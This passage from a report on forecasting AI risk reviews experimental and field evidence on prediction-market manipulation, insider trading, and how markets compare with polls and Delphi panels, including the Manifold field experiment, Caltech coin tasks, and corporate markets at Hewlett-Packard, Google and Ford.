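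Traders have to recognise manipulation to correct the price, and Veiga and Vorsatz's results are less reassuring on this point. In half of their sessions, they added a robot that had no information about the contract's value. Twenty-five seconds into each five-minute round, it started bidding slightly above the best offer. Once it had bought ten contracts, it sold everything it held. The students knew that an uninformed robot was taking part, but not how it traded.

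When four students knew the exact value and that value was 125, the robot raised the average price over the round from 234 to 303. Veiga and Vorsatz think the other students mistook the robot's early purchases for those of an insider. The robot had no significant effect on the average price in the other eight combinations of value and information, or on the last price of the round in any of the nine. The one significant effect on average prices had a p-value of 0.046 and could be chance. If the nine comparisons were independent and the robot had no effect, at least one result this extreme would turn up about 35% of the time. But an earlier experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz, with three informed traders out of twelve, found the same pattern, and there the last price rose as well.

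The robot also made money. A student who never traded would have earned 1,367 units a round on average, and the robot earned between 1,391 and 1,502, depending on how Veiga and Vorsatz had distributed the information. It always did better than the average uninformed student. This counts against the claim that manipulators lose money to everyone else, at least when the manipulator can sell again before the asset's true value is revealed.

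Deck, Lin and Porter (2013), in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*, found, however, that single-minded, well-funded manipulators could destroy a laboratory market's ability to pool information. Porter had also worked on the reassuring experiment seven years earlier, so the results probably differ because of the experiments' designs, not the researchers' outlook.

How well manipulators succeed seems to depend largely on their budgets and motives. In Hanson, Oprea and Porter's experiment, manipulators received a bonus on top of their trading profits, so whatever they spent moving the price came out of their own earnings. A manipulator who cares only about the published price has no such reason to stop, and one with a large budget does not run out of money before the other traders do.

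The results also depend on how much the other traders learn from the price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who ignored the price and kept their own beliefs undid part of the outsider's push, while traders who moved their beliefs all the way to the market price undid none of it. Yet markets pool information through traders learning from each other's trades. A trader who had seen only TT and watched the price of heads rise would be right to raise their estimate if the buyer had seen HHTT, but would be fooled if the buyer wanted to mislead people.

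### A field experiment on 817 markets

Laboratory experiments can include only a few markets, and most of the traders are students. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore used Manifold, a website where about 10,000 active users traded on questions that other users had written. They traded in a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. Many of the questions in the sample were about AI and how fast it would develop.

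Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each of 817 markets to one of three groups. In one group they bought enough contracts to raise the price by five percentage points, in another they lowered it by five points, and in the third they did nothing. Each market had at least ten traders, and 27 on average. They skipped any market where the move would have cost more than 200 units of play money, an amount a user could buy for two dollars.

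The gap between the raised and lowered groups was about ten points immediately after the trades, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Among markets still open after 60 days, the gap was 5.9 points, so a single bet two months earlier was still making prices about three points too high or too low on average.

Earlier field experiments had found that such effects disappear quickly. Colin Camerer placed bets on racehorses in the 1990s and cancelled them about twelve minutes later, and the effect on the odds was gone within about 20 minutes. But bettors at a racetrack have seen many similar races and learn the result within the hour, so they are likely to agree on what the odds should be. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets on two linked election markets in 2000, too few to detect an effect of a few points after several weeks.

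Prices recovered more in markets with more traders. After a week, they had reversed 33% of the push in markets with more traders than the median, compared with 17% in the rest. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, they had reversed 37%. Prices recovered by 47% on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting website that collects probabilities instead of running trades, and by 23% on other questions. Traders on the Metaculus questions could compare the price with an independent estimate. These differences are only suggestive, since the p-values for the number of traders and for Metaculus were 0.056 and 0.096, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

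Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment with contracts traded in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. They moved prices up or down by four points in 110 markets, at an average cost of $15.72. The price gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank substantially over six days, but the raised markets still had higher prices on every day. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, recovery was similar for play money (51%) and redeemable currency (43%).

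The persistence may come partly from the small size of the push. A price that goes from 0.40 to 0.45 looks as if somebody has learned something, while a jump to 0.95 prompts people to check. The scoring rule also gives traders less reason to correct small errors. If the right price is 0.10 and b is 100, a trader expects to earn $176 by correcting a price of 0.90 but only $2.07 by correcting a price of 0.05, which is too little to justify an afternoon of research.

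Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger of manipulation, because they made only one trade per market and a determined manipulator could keep trading. They also left out questions that would resolve after 2025, because they thought very long-run markets may be easier to manipulate. Many AI risk questions would take that long to resolve.

A manipulator can also do damage without moving the price. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants acting as managers used market prices to make decisions. When there were manipulators in the market, managers underused the information in the prices. Managers who merely suspected manipulation also chose worse policies, even when there was none. A company that disliked a market's estimate of its risks might therefore be able to undermine trust in it without trading, by correctly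 pointing out that someone might have manipulated the price.

### AI company staff as traders

If AI companies forbid their staff to trade, the market loses the small minority of traders who, according to Bossaerts's evidence, make the price informative. If the companies allow it, careful outsiders would stay away, by the reasoning of the no-trade theorem, and the insiders could win only the sponsor's subsidy.

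Letting insiders trade also gives them a reason to withhold information. A researcher who discovers that a model can break into hospital software would earn the most by buying contracts before telling colleagues. Few safety teams would want that, since an early internal warning matters more than an accurate market price.

Insiders may also be able to change the outcome they are betting on. Traders may already be doing something similar in financial contracts. *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds* (Bulusu, 2026) reports on research from Stanford University and Singapore Management University into Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs five-minute contracts linked to bitcoin. The researchers found unusual bitcoin trading when these contracts settled, which resulted in brief, localised manipulation of the bitcoin price. Moving that price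 takes a lot of money, whereas a contract on whether a company will release a model by June, or report a serious incident this year, may depend on a decision by three or four people.

A ban on staff trading would not remove the motive to manipulate the published estimate. Even without inside information, investors in a company could gain from a low estimate of its risks, especially while legislators were debating a bill, and rival companies or campaigners could gain from a high one.

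Supporters of prediction markets reasonably answer that subsidies attract informed traders and that manipulators end up losing money to those traders. How much a manipulator loses depends on how far they move the price. Take the heavily subsidised market above, with b at about 113,000, and suppose that the right price is 0.10. Someone who wants to halve the published risk to 0.05 has to stake about $78,000, but gets it back with a profit of $6,100 if there is no attack. The expected loss is only about $2,300. An informed trader who moves the price back expects to gain the same amount, which is a fair reward for someone who already knows the answer but not for someone who would need a month to find out. The manipulator may have to pay again each time a trader corrects the price, but that would still be cheap for a large AI company with a law at stake.

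The reply is stronger where several people already know enough to see that a price is wrong, as they would on whether a released model can pass a public hacking test. It is weakest where only the manipulator's own staff know enough. For some protection in such a case, a sponsor could publish an independent estimate beside the price, from a panel that does not trade, since the Manifold markets with a Metaculus forecast to compare against seem to have recovered better. The sponsor could also report the average price over several months instead of the latest one, so that a manipulator would have to keep the price distorted for longer.

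## Laboratory contests between markets, polls and Delphi panels

An independent panel is a useful check on a market price only if the panel's estimate is good. A few experimenters have tested this by giving markets, polls and panels the same task and comparing the answers. Most used small groups of students, and which method did best depended on who knew what and on whether people had a reason to mislead one another.

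### Four mechanisms and a set of coins

Healy and colleagues ran the most direct contest. Companies had begun to copy the double auctions that worked well for elections, and the researchers wanted to know whether such a market still works when few people trade and the evidence is complicated. They put inexperienced Caltech undergraduates into groups of three. Some groups used a double auction and an iterated poll, and the others used Hanson's market scoring rule and a parimutuel market, with eight periods for each mechanism.

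With two states, the task was the one in the coin example. With eight states, there were three coins, which the experimenters flipped in a secret order. Coin X lands heads 20% of the time, and coins Y and Z 40%. Y lands the same way up as X two thirds of the time, which is the only thing that distinguishes it from Z. Each student privately saw three, five or seven rounds of flips, and the group then had to give a probability for each of the eight possible results of one more round. The rules imply these probabilities:

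| Result | Before seeing any flips | If the order is X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| TTH | 0.138 | 0.213 |
| THT | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| HTT | 0.138 | 0.040 |
| THH | 0.071 | 0.107 |
| HTH | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| HHT | 0.071 | 0.080 |
| HHH | 0.053 | 0.053 |

The hospital question has the same size if it depends on three yes-or-no facts.

Healy and colleagues measured error as the straight-line distance between a mechanism's final probabilities and the pooled-information benchmark, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps for each state. In the table below, a period counts as an improvement if the final probabilities were closer to the benchmark than the starting ones, which ignore all the flips. A mirage is a period in which the probabilities moved in the wrong direction.

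| Measure | Double auction | Parimutuel | Market scoring rule | Iterated poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states: average error | 0.262 | 0.295 | 0.419 | 0.266 |
| Two states: periods with an improvement | 37.5% | 39.3% | 35.5% | 40.6% |
| Two states: mirages | 13 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 14 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Eight states: average error | 0.696 | 0.605 | 0.527 | 0.418 |
| Eight states: periods with an improvement | 0% | 4.4% | 25.0% | 31.3% |
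| Eight states: mirages | 13 of 32 | 7 of 23 | 7 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

With two states, the double auction and the poll did about equally well. With eight, the poll was clearly better than the double auction (p < 0.001) and the parimutuel market (p = 0.001), but its lead over the scoring rule could easily be due to chance (p = 0.324).

These figures come from the slides of an April 2008 talk. Healy and colleagues' 2010 article has the same main conclusion, that the poll outperforms the double auction when information is complex.

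The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Only four groups used each mechanism in each setting, and each group played eight periods, for a total of 32. A rank test that compares four group averages with four others can't produce a p-value below about 0.03, so the reported values must come from treating each period as a separate observation, although the same three people played all eight. The comparison between the double auction and the poll is the most reliable because the same students used both.

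### Worse than ignoring the evidence

The poll won, but ignoring every flip and keeping the starting probabilities would have been more accurate on average. In either setting, the starting probabilities are never more than about 0.14 from the benchmark, because the evidence can only shift them so far. Every average error in the table is well above 0.14. With eight states, the double auction never improved on the starting probabilities, and the poll did so in only 10 of 32 periods.

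This comparison sets a high standard for the mechanisms, because the rules of the game gave the students exact starting odds. No such odds exist for an attack on a hospital network, so a group that does worse than exact odds might still improve on an organiser's guess. But Caltech students who knew the odds and held real evidence usually ended up further from the best answer than they had started, and they didn't improve significantly over eight periods.

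A mirage is particularly harmful to anyone who relies on the result. In the coin example, the nine flips raise the chance of heads from 0.300 to 0.317. If the price ended at 0.28, an analyst would conclude that the group had evidence for coin X, when its evidence favoured Y. With eight states, the poll avoided mirages better than the double auction did. With two states, it produced 12 mirages in 32 periods, about as many as the other methods, while random guessing would give about 16.

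Healy and colleagues also looked for what they call confusion, meaning results that no set of flips could justify, such as a chance of heads above 0.4. With two states, the poll gave confused results in 11 periods, more than any other mechanism, though usually by very little. With eight states, every mechanism gave confused results in every period. The researchers then counted how many of the six probabilities that should change had moved in the right direction. Random guessing would average three. The double auction averaged 3.03, the scoring rule 3.69, the parimutuel market 3.70 and the poll 3.97.

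### Why the poll did better

The slides list four possible reasons for the poll's success, one of which is that its members all had the same incentive. The poll had five rounds, and everyone received the same payment based on the final average. With eight states, each person earned ln(8 × the probability that the average gave to the true result) dollars. If the average gave the true result a probability of 0.32, each member gained 94 cents, and if it gave 0.05, each lost 92 cents. Nobody could profit from misleading the others. Healy and colleagues looked for attempts to mislead by counting participants who first moved away from the benchmark and later towards it. They found 14 in the double auction, 12 in the parimutuel market, 5 in the scoring rule and 3 in the poll. Some of these people may have been confused and then corrected themselves.

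Shared pay still gives participants a reason to exaggerate. If, in the last round of a three-person poll, you think the probability should be 0.5 and expect the other two to say 0.3, you have to report 0.9 to bring the average to 0.5. So a person's final report may not be their honest probability, even if the average is a good one.

The poll also gave people a reason to take part. Like the scoring rule, it always offered an expected profit, which cost the experimenters about 26 cents per person per period with two states and 35 cents with eight. A double auction or a parimutuel market only moves money between traders, so a careful trader has reason to stay out, as Milgrom and Stokey's theorem predicts. In the parimutuel market, nobody bought a ticket in 4 of the 32 two-state periods and 9 of the 32 eight-state periods. The subsidy can't explain why the poll did better than the scoring rule,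 if it really did, because both had the same subsidy.

A third explanation is limited attention. Traders in the double auction made 5.0 trades a minute with two contracts and only 2.6 with eight, when the two busiest contracts accounted for 46% of the trades and the two quietest for 8%. The chances of TTT and HHH are 0.320 and 0.053 whatever the order of the coins, so any student who had worked through the rules could have profited by correcting those two prices without any evidence. The double auction still had larger errors on both than any other mechanism.

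The double auctions with more trades, or with trades spread more evenly, weren't significantly more accurate, which weakens the attention explanation. The expected pattern does appear with the scoring rule, where differences in how evenly people spread their moves accounted for about half the variation in error.

The last explanation is that the poll averages people's reports, while under the scoring rule whoever trades last sets the price, so one careless person can spoil the result. With two states, the scoring rule's final price was worse than average in 18 periods. In the poll, the last individual report was worse than average in 28 periods, but the group's prediction was worse than average in only 8. Exaggerated reports may explain some of those 28.

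Few of these advantages carry over to a panel on AI risk. Everyone in the poll knew that payment would follow within minutes, once the experimenters revealed the true result. A panel that estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe this century can't promise its members this, and they may work for companies with an interest in the answer. Each member of a panel of thirty also controls only a thirtieth of the average, compared with a third in a group of three, and so has much less reason to think hard for a shared reward.

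The experiment also didn't test a full Delphi panel, although the slides and the article both call the poll "Delphi". The students saw only numbers, so a student whose estimate matched the average could easily take the match as reassurance and not move. But if the others reached the same number from different flips, the student should move to a more extreme estimate.

### Giving traders turns

Part of the poll's advantage may come from its timetable, since everybody reports in every round and nobody can wait for the others. A market can follow a similar timetable. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, compared variants of the market scoring rule in the laboratory and found that markets in which traders moved in a fixed order pooled information more accurately than markets in which anyone could trade at any time. Whether traders stated a probability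 directly or bought contracts from the market maker made no significant difference.

Trading in a fixed order probably helps because it makes inaction informative. If Ann leaves the price alone on her turn, Ben knows that she has looked at it and found nothing to correct. In an open market, she may not have looked at all. The hat puzzle in Galanis's experiments depends on this kind of inference.

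Jian and Sami also tested predictions about when traders hide what they know, which should depend on whether pieces of evidence overlap or complete one another. Coin flips overlap, in that the first person to trade on heads takes some of the profit available to the next person who has seen heads, so traders do better by trading early. The two random bits complete one another, because neither is worth anything alone. If Ann showed Ben her bit, he would know the answer and could take all the profit, so each would rather wait for the other.

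In the experiment's fixed-order markets, traders delayed more when the evidence was complementary, and information reached the price more slowly, as theory had predicted. Theory had also predicted that they would bluff more, but they didn't.

Waiting to trade could be a serious problem on a question about a new kind of attack. One specialist may know about a flaw in hospital software and another about a model able to exploit it, and each fact may look unimportant without the other. A sponsor could ask twenty specialists to take turns, each having to move the price or pass on a set day every month.

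### When everyone knows about the same

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, chose a different kind of task. They took ten questions from almanacs on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, because they regarded such questions as typical of much forecasting. In one, participants learned that 4.1% of Americans were aged 65 or over in 1900 and had to estimate the percentage in 2000.

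The experiment involved 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania in 44 groups, nearly all with four to six members. Eleven groups used each of the four methods. People in face-to-face meetings talked until they agreed on an answer. People in nominal groups wrote down estimates alone, discussed them around a table and then wrote final estimates alone. Delphi participants used software for two rounds and saw their group's estimates and comments in between. Traders used play money with an automated market maker, and trading started from the figure given in the question.

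Before the experiment, eight specialists predicted how the methods would rank. They included Hanson, Zitzewitz and Gene Rowe, a psychologist who studies Delphi. Together they ranked Delphi first, followed by prediction markets, nominal groups and meetings, and none expected meetings to beat any of the structured methods. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points and its improvement on the simple average of the estimates group members made before interacting.

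| Method | Average error | Improvement on the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 0.54 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | 0.41 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0.17 |
| Face-to-face meeting | 7.21 | Not measured |

The overall differences between the four methods weren't statistically significant. On individual questions, Delphi was significantly better than meetings twice and never significantly worse, while the markets were significantly worse than meetings three times and never significantly better. The experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, because it had eleven groups per method and the meetings' average error ranged from 0.9 points on one question to 15 on another.

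The second column of the table is the more useful one. Delphi groups were 3.6 points more accurate than their members were individually, but averaging the members' first estimates would have gained about 3.1 of those points. The second round, the comments and the software added only the remaining 0.5. For markets and nominal groups, the gain over the average wasn't significant.

Graefe and Armstrong expected this, since exchanging information helps little when everyone has the same information. If AI experts have mostly read the same public reports, a one-round survey may be almost as accurate as a three-month panel.

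The markets were at some disadvantage because traders could not explain their trades and had weak incentives. The three best traders in each group won $6, $5 and $4, so in a group of four only one trader won nothing, and first place paid $2 more than third. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded market could do, though many companies' internal markets also have few traders and small prizes.

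Graefe and Armstrong also asked participants to rate the method they had used. Nominal groups got the best score on seven of eight measures. Prediction markets got the worst score on six and the second worst on the other two, and traders found it much harder to take part than other participants did, even though their software was designed for beginners. Delphi groups reported the most disagreement but were the most confident in their group's answers. Members of face-to-face meetings were the least confident, even though they found the process cooperative.

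Such ratings matter more for a panel of specialists than for students hired for an hour. A busy security engineer who finds the method tedious or confusing may drop out, and the organiser then loses that person's knowledge. However, Graefe and Armstrong found no evidence that groups that enjoy the process give better answers.

### What changes between Delphi rounds

Earlier experiments with similar tasks favour Delphi but are not conclusive. In a 1999 review, Rowe and the psychologist George Wright found that Delphi beat unstructured discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. When Graefe and Armstrong left out two studies that hadn't measured accuracy on numerical questions, the count was three wins to one loss. Against a plain average of individual answers, Rowe and Wright counted twelve wins for Delphi, two losses and two ties. These tallies give small studies as much weight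 as large ones and don't show how large the gains were.

A 1973 study by Gustafson and co-authors found that nominal groups, whose members make private estimates before and after a face-to-face discussion, were more accurate than Delphi groups. Two later studies found no difference. Anonymity and written feedback are supposed to protect a Delphi panel from dominant talkers, but the nominal group format seems to do about as well, at least among students with no boss in the room.

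An example shows why extra rounds can do so little. Suppose five experts estimate how many months it will take for some hacking ability to appear in a public model. They answer 6, 10, 14, 24 and 30, and the truth is 24. The organiser reports the median, 14, and everyone moves halfway towards it. The new answers are 10, 12, 14, 19 and 22. The panel now agrees much more closely, but the median is still 14, because a median can't change as long as people move towards it without going past it. The mean has become worse, falling from 16.8 to 15.4, because the people with the best answers moved too.

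If only the two lowest had moved, the mean would have risen to 18. So feedback that contains only a statistic improves the mean only if the experts furthest out are more willing to move than those who are right, and with partial moves it doesn't improve the median at all. The median shifts when someone learns something, for example if the expert who said 24 explains that every model still fails a difficult test. If the experts at 10 and 14 move to 22 as a result, the median becomes 22.

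Convergence among a panel's answers is therefore poor evidence that they are accurate. The estimates in RAND's first Delphi study, on atomic bombs, could have converged just as much if everyone had simply moved toward the middle.

In an experiment published in 1996, Rowe and Wright found that people who received one another's reasons were less willing to change their estimates than people who received only statistics, but the changes they made were more often improvements. An organiser who judges a panel by how much its members converge would therefore prefer statistical feedback, even though it is less informative.

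Sharing reasons can also encourage conformity. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) warn that Delphi panellists may give way to group pressure even without meeting, but consider the method greatly underused. They note that it is cheap and works for nearly any forecasting problem, while a market needs many participants and a clear outcome. They also expect written reasons to reassure the people who use a forecast in a way that a price alone does not.

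### When each person holds a different piece

Almanac questions are an easy test for surveys because participants have little information to pool. Psychologists who study committees test the opposite case with a standard task called the hidden profile, in which the evidence everyone shares points to the wrong answer.

Suppose three specialists have to recommend one of two security systems to a hospital. System A has three strengths, which all three specialists know. System B has six, but each specialist knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each specialist therefore prefers A, by three strengths to two, although B wins six to three once they combine what they know. A survey would find unanimous support for A, and an iterated poll would make matters worse by showing the specialists that they all agree.

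A classic Delphi panel could fail in the same way, because it asks only people with unusual answers for their reasons, and here nobody's answer is unusual. The panel would find the right answer only if the organisers asked everyone to list the evidence for both systems.

Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020), in *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions*, compared discussion groups with markets on a hidden-profile task. The groups outperformed the markets when participants had no conflicts of interest, but the markets did better when conflicts were present. Participants trusted groups more than markets to uncover the hidden answer. A second study generalised the findings.

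Both results make sense. People who want the same thing can tell each other what they know, which is much faster than inferring it from prices. When people have competing interests, they can withhold or distort what they know in a discussion without losing money, but in a market they lose money by trading against their own evidence.

Panels on AI risk are likely to include people with conflicts of interest. One member may own shares in an AI company, another may campaign for a ban on its products, and a third may hope for a government contract. Delphi's anonymity keeps a senior figure from intimidating a junior one but doesn't stop either from submitting a slanted estimate. Conflicts in a laboratory are small enough for trading profits to outweigh them, so the advantage that markets had among students may not hold when the conflicts are larger.

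The article by UC Riverside (2020) presents markets more favourably than the results justify. In it, Maciejovsky says that "markets are reliable and less susceptible to bias" and that large organisations could benefit from them. That holds for the condition with conflicts, but an organisation whose staff share a goal would do better to hold a discussion.

The two researchers had studied competition much earlier, using a task where the difficulty lay in reasoning rather than in combining scattered facts. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007) used the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to choose the cards that could disprove the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. Most people pick A and 4, but the right answer is A and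 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

The researchers had participants bid against one another in auctions instead of discussing the puzzle. Participants learned as much as groups that cooperated, and they applied what they had learned to new problems. The researchers attributed this to pooled information and feedback from payoffs. People who bid on the wrong card lost money immediately and could see that they had misunderstood the rule.

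Traders on AI risk would rarely get quick feedback from a market, but a colleague in a discussion could point out a mistake the same day.

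## Markets and forecasting polls outside the laboratory

The laboratory contests used small groups of students, and the experimenters made up the questions or took them from almanacs. Outside the laboratory, thousands of people have forecast wars, elections and product sales, sometimes with their own money. But Chen and Plott, who ran markets inside the computer company Hewlett-Packard, reported that they could not check their prices against a benchmark based on the traders' pooled information (*Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, 2002).

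Field researchers instead score forecasts against what happened, usually with Brier's quadratic rule. If an event occurs after a forecast of 70%, the score is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Lower scores are better. Some researchers add the squared error on the event not occurring, which doubles every score. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on the first scale and 0.50 on the second.

A score for a single event means little. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares forecasts from the last month of the 2024 US presidential campaign. On the first scale, Polymarket scored 0.166, the betting exchange Betfair 0.176, a consensus of British bookmakers 0.179, and Kalshi, an exchange under US federal oversight, 0.185. Steady forecasts of 57% to 59% for Donald Trump would have scored about the same. Polymarket came first because its traders gave Trump, who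 won, a slightly higher chance. If he had lost, the order would probably have been reversed.

According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), Berg and co-authors compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 opinion polls and found that the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. But the polls covered only five presidential elections. They also asked people how they would vote now, not who they thought would win. A fairer test would compare the market with polls that ask people for probabilities.

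### Forecasters assigned to a market or a poll

That test came out of a forecasting tournament begun in 2011 by IARPA, which also funded the DAGGRE market. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, five university groups forecast the answers to 500 questions, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. The project called the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters.

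*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment within the project in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events over two ten-month seasons. The researchers randomly assigned each person to trade in a double auction, to state probabilities alone, or to state them in a team of up to 15. Traders competed on earnings and everyone else on Brier scores. The researchers moved superforecasters into a separate group, so the results describe motivated volunteers but not the very best forecasters.

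In both seasons, the market was more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. Atanasov's team then gave old forecasts less weight, gave people with better records more weight, and recalibrated the combined probability. After these adjustments, the team polls beat the market, with the largest lead early in long-running questions. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10% to 20%. Forecasters in the team polls could argue and share evidence, so some of the reduction may come from discussion rather than polling.

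Atanasov thinks skill explains much of the result. After about twenty questions, the researchers could identify the better forecasters and give them more weight. Accurate forecasters also tended to revise their estimates often and by small amounts. Self-rated experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than people who rated themselves modestly. This is a problem for markets, where traders decide how much to bet by judging whether they know more than everyone else.

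It is also awkward for a panel on AI risk, where the organiser may have little to judge experts by except reputation and self-reported expertise. Discounting old answers is easy, but weighting experts by their track record requires about twenty resolved questions each, and few specialists in AI security are likely to have that many. Atanasov adds that a market with thousands of traders and large sums of real money might have done better than the one in the experiment.

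### Asking traders what they believe

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, compared the two methods using the same people. In the tournament's third year, 535 volunteers traded on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by the end of 2013. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Traders had to state a probability for the event before each order. The table gives average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2. Rows three to five each add one adjustment to the row above.

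| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| More weight for people with better records | 0.217 |
| Combined probability pushed towards 0 or 1 | 0.210 |
| Average of the price and the fully adjusted beliefs | 0.210 |

The fully adjusted beliefs were not significantly better than the price (p = 0.15). The gap was small, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%. Averaging the beliefs with the price gave the same score as beliefs alone, but it improved on the price much more consistently, for 85% of the questions (p = 0.004). The traders evidently knew things that their trades had not put into the price. This is consistent with Page and Siemroth's laboratory estimate that prices contain less than half of private information.

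The last adjustment to the beliefs, known as extremizing, replaces the combined probability p with

p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²),

which squares the odds. When three people separately see HHTT in the coin example, the formula moves their average probability for type Y from 0.69 to 0.84, more than half of the way to the benchmark of 0.92. If all three had watched the same four flips, 0.69 would already be right and the formula would spoil it.

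Dana and colleagues took the exponent of 2 from an earlier year's forecasts, so it reflects how much those forecasters' evidence overlapped on those questions. Forecasts from experts who have all read the same AI safety reports probably need a smaller exponent, but nobody has enough resolved questions about AI disasters to estimate it. The choice matters a great deal for small probabilities, because an exponent of 2 turns an average of 5% into about 0.3%.

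Stated beliefs helped most when a question was far from resolution. In the first half of a question's life, the adjusted beliefs scored 0.232 and the price 0.271, where lower is better. In the second half, the price was slightly better, at 0.185 against 0.191. Beliefs also did better when trading was thin, which Dana and colleagues measured by the gap between the best bid and the best offer. Their regression implies that the two methods were equally accurate about three months before resolution when there was no gap. When the gap was ten percentage points, they were equally accurate about seven weeks before resolution, and beliefs did better at any earlier date.

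One possible explanation is that early in a question, some people with useful evidence placed orders that nobody accepted, so their views never reached the price. Dana and colleagues tested this by adding the beliefs submitted with unmatched orders, but the combined forecast did not improve. They don't know what extra information the beliefs contained.

Traders could see the latest price when they stated their beliefs, an advantage that a panel without a market would lack. Their incentives were also unusual. They received a $250 gift card if they traded on at least 25 questions, however well they did, and beyond that competed only for a place on a leaderboard. These incentives seem to have been enough for highly educated volunteers with nothing to gain by lying, but they might not be enough for people whose employer could lose money over the answer.

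When public data are plentiful, the choice of forecasting method may hardly matter. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) found that betting markets were only very slightly more accurate than polls of fans across thousands of American football games. Very simple statistical models came close to the markets.

### Markets inside companies

The closest equivalent outside the laboratory to a small group of AI specialists is a market inside a company, where a few dozen colleagues each know something that outsiders don't. Chen and Plott used such markets to make twelve forecasts at Hewlett-Packard between 1996 and 1999, most of them of a product's monthly sales three months ahead. Between 7 and 26 people traded in each market for a week, at lunchtime and in the evening, with one contract for each range of possible sales. Chen and Plott picked marketing and finance staff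 who they thought had different relevant information. To keep trading going, they added about five people from the company's research laboratories who knew little about the products.

Hewlett-Packard had an official forecast for eight of the twelve markets, and the market was closer to the outcome in six. The advantage was small. The errors that Chen and Plott list average about 20% for the market and 22% for the official forecasts, and in three of the six cases where the market was closer, the two forecasts were nearly identical. The comparison may understate what the market contributed, because some anecdotal evidence suggests that the company's forecasters had used the prices. It may also overstate the market's advantage, because managers used the official forecast to set sales quotas and may not have wanted a purely honest number. *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*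 reports that a related betting mechanism at the chipmaker Intel beat the official forecast 59% of the time.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied larger markets at Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries in *Corporate Prediction Markets*. At Ford, selected staff forecast weekly sales of six car models by trading with a market maker that used Hanson's logarithmic rule. The market's forecasts had a mean squared error 25% lower than that of the company's expert forecaster, so a typical error was about 13% smaller. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.104).

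Ford's other market did worse. Staff traded on whether focus groups would like proposed features such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, and prices were much too high. Features with mixed support among the traders apparently never reached the required level of interest.

Google let all its employees trade on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. In one case, the company had failed for six quarters to meet its goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project, and traders bet heavily that it would fail again. Management changed its plans and made the hire that quarter. Junior staff may not want to deliver this kind of bad news in person.

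Prices in Google's prediction markets were biased towards optimism at first. People working on a project, and their friends, made about 10% of the trades on it. They were more likely to bet on success, and earned about as much as other traders. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and earned more. The bias had disappeared by the end of the period Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied, as experienced traders bet against it and weaker ones dropped out.

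An AI company could run a similar market on whether its next model will pass a safety test, without disclosing anything to outsiders. The evidence from Google suggests that the model's developers would be too hopeful, and that knowledgeable colleagues elsewhere in the company would correct them. But those colleagues can do so only if they are allowed to know about the project. Google's markets covered just over 60% of its quarterly goals, partly because some projects were too confidential to open to everyone. At an AI company, the most dangerous capabilities may well be too confidential as well. Google's traders also saw results every quarter, which gave them many chances to learn.

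### Exchanges with many traders

Public exchanges are now far larger than these company markets. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices with surveys and with forecasts derived from financial markets. According to Galanis's summary, Kalshi was at least as accurate as professional forecasters on US inflation and growth figures. Diercks and colleagues also value the prices because they update continuously and give a probability for each possible result, while many surveys give only a single number.

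This is a strong result for recurring questions. Economic statistics appear on a fixed schedule, nobody disputes the published numbers, and many people have reason to study them.

*Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament team, is less favourable to markets. On interest-rate decisions by four central banks, the company's superforecasters averaged a daily score of 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159 (lower is better), and did better on 76% of days. Good Judgment sells these forecasts, so it had an interest in the outcome. The 1,756 daily forecasts cover far fewer meetings, and forecasts for the same meeting on consecutive days are nearly identical.

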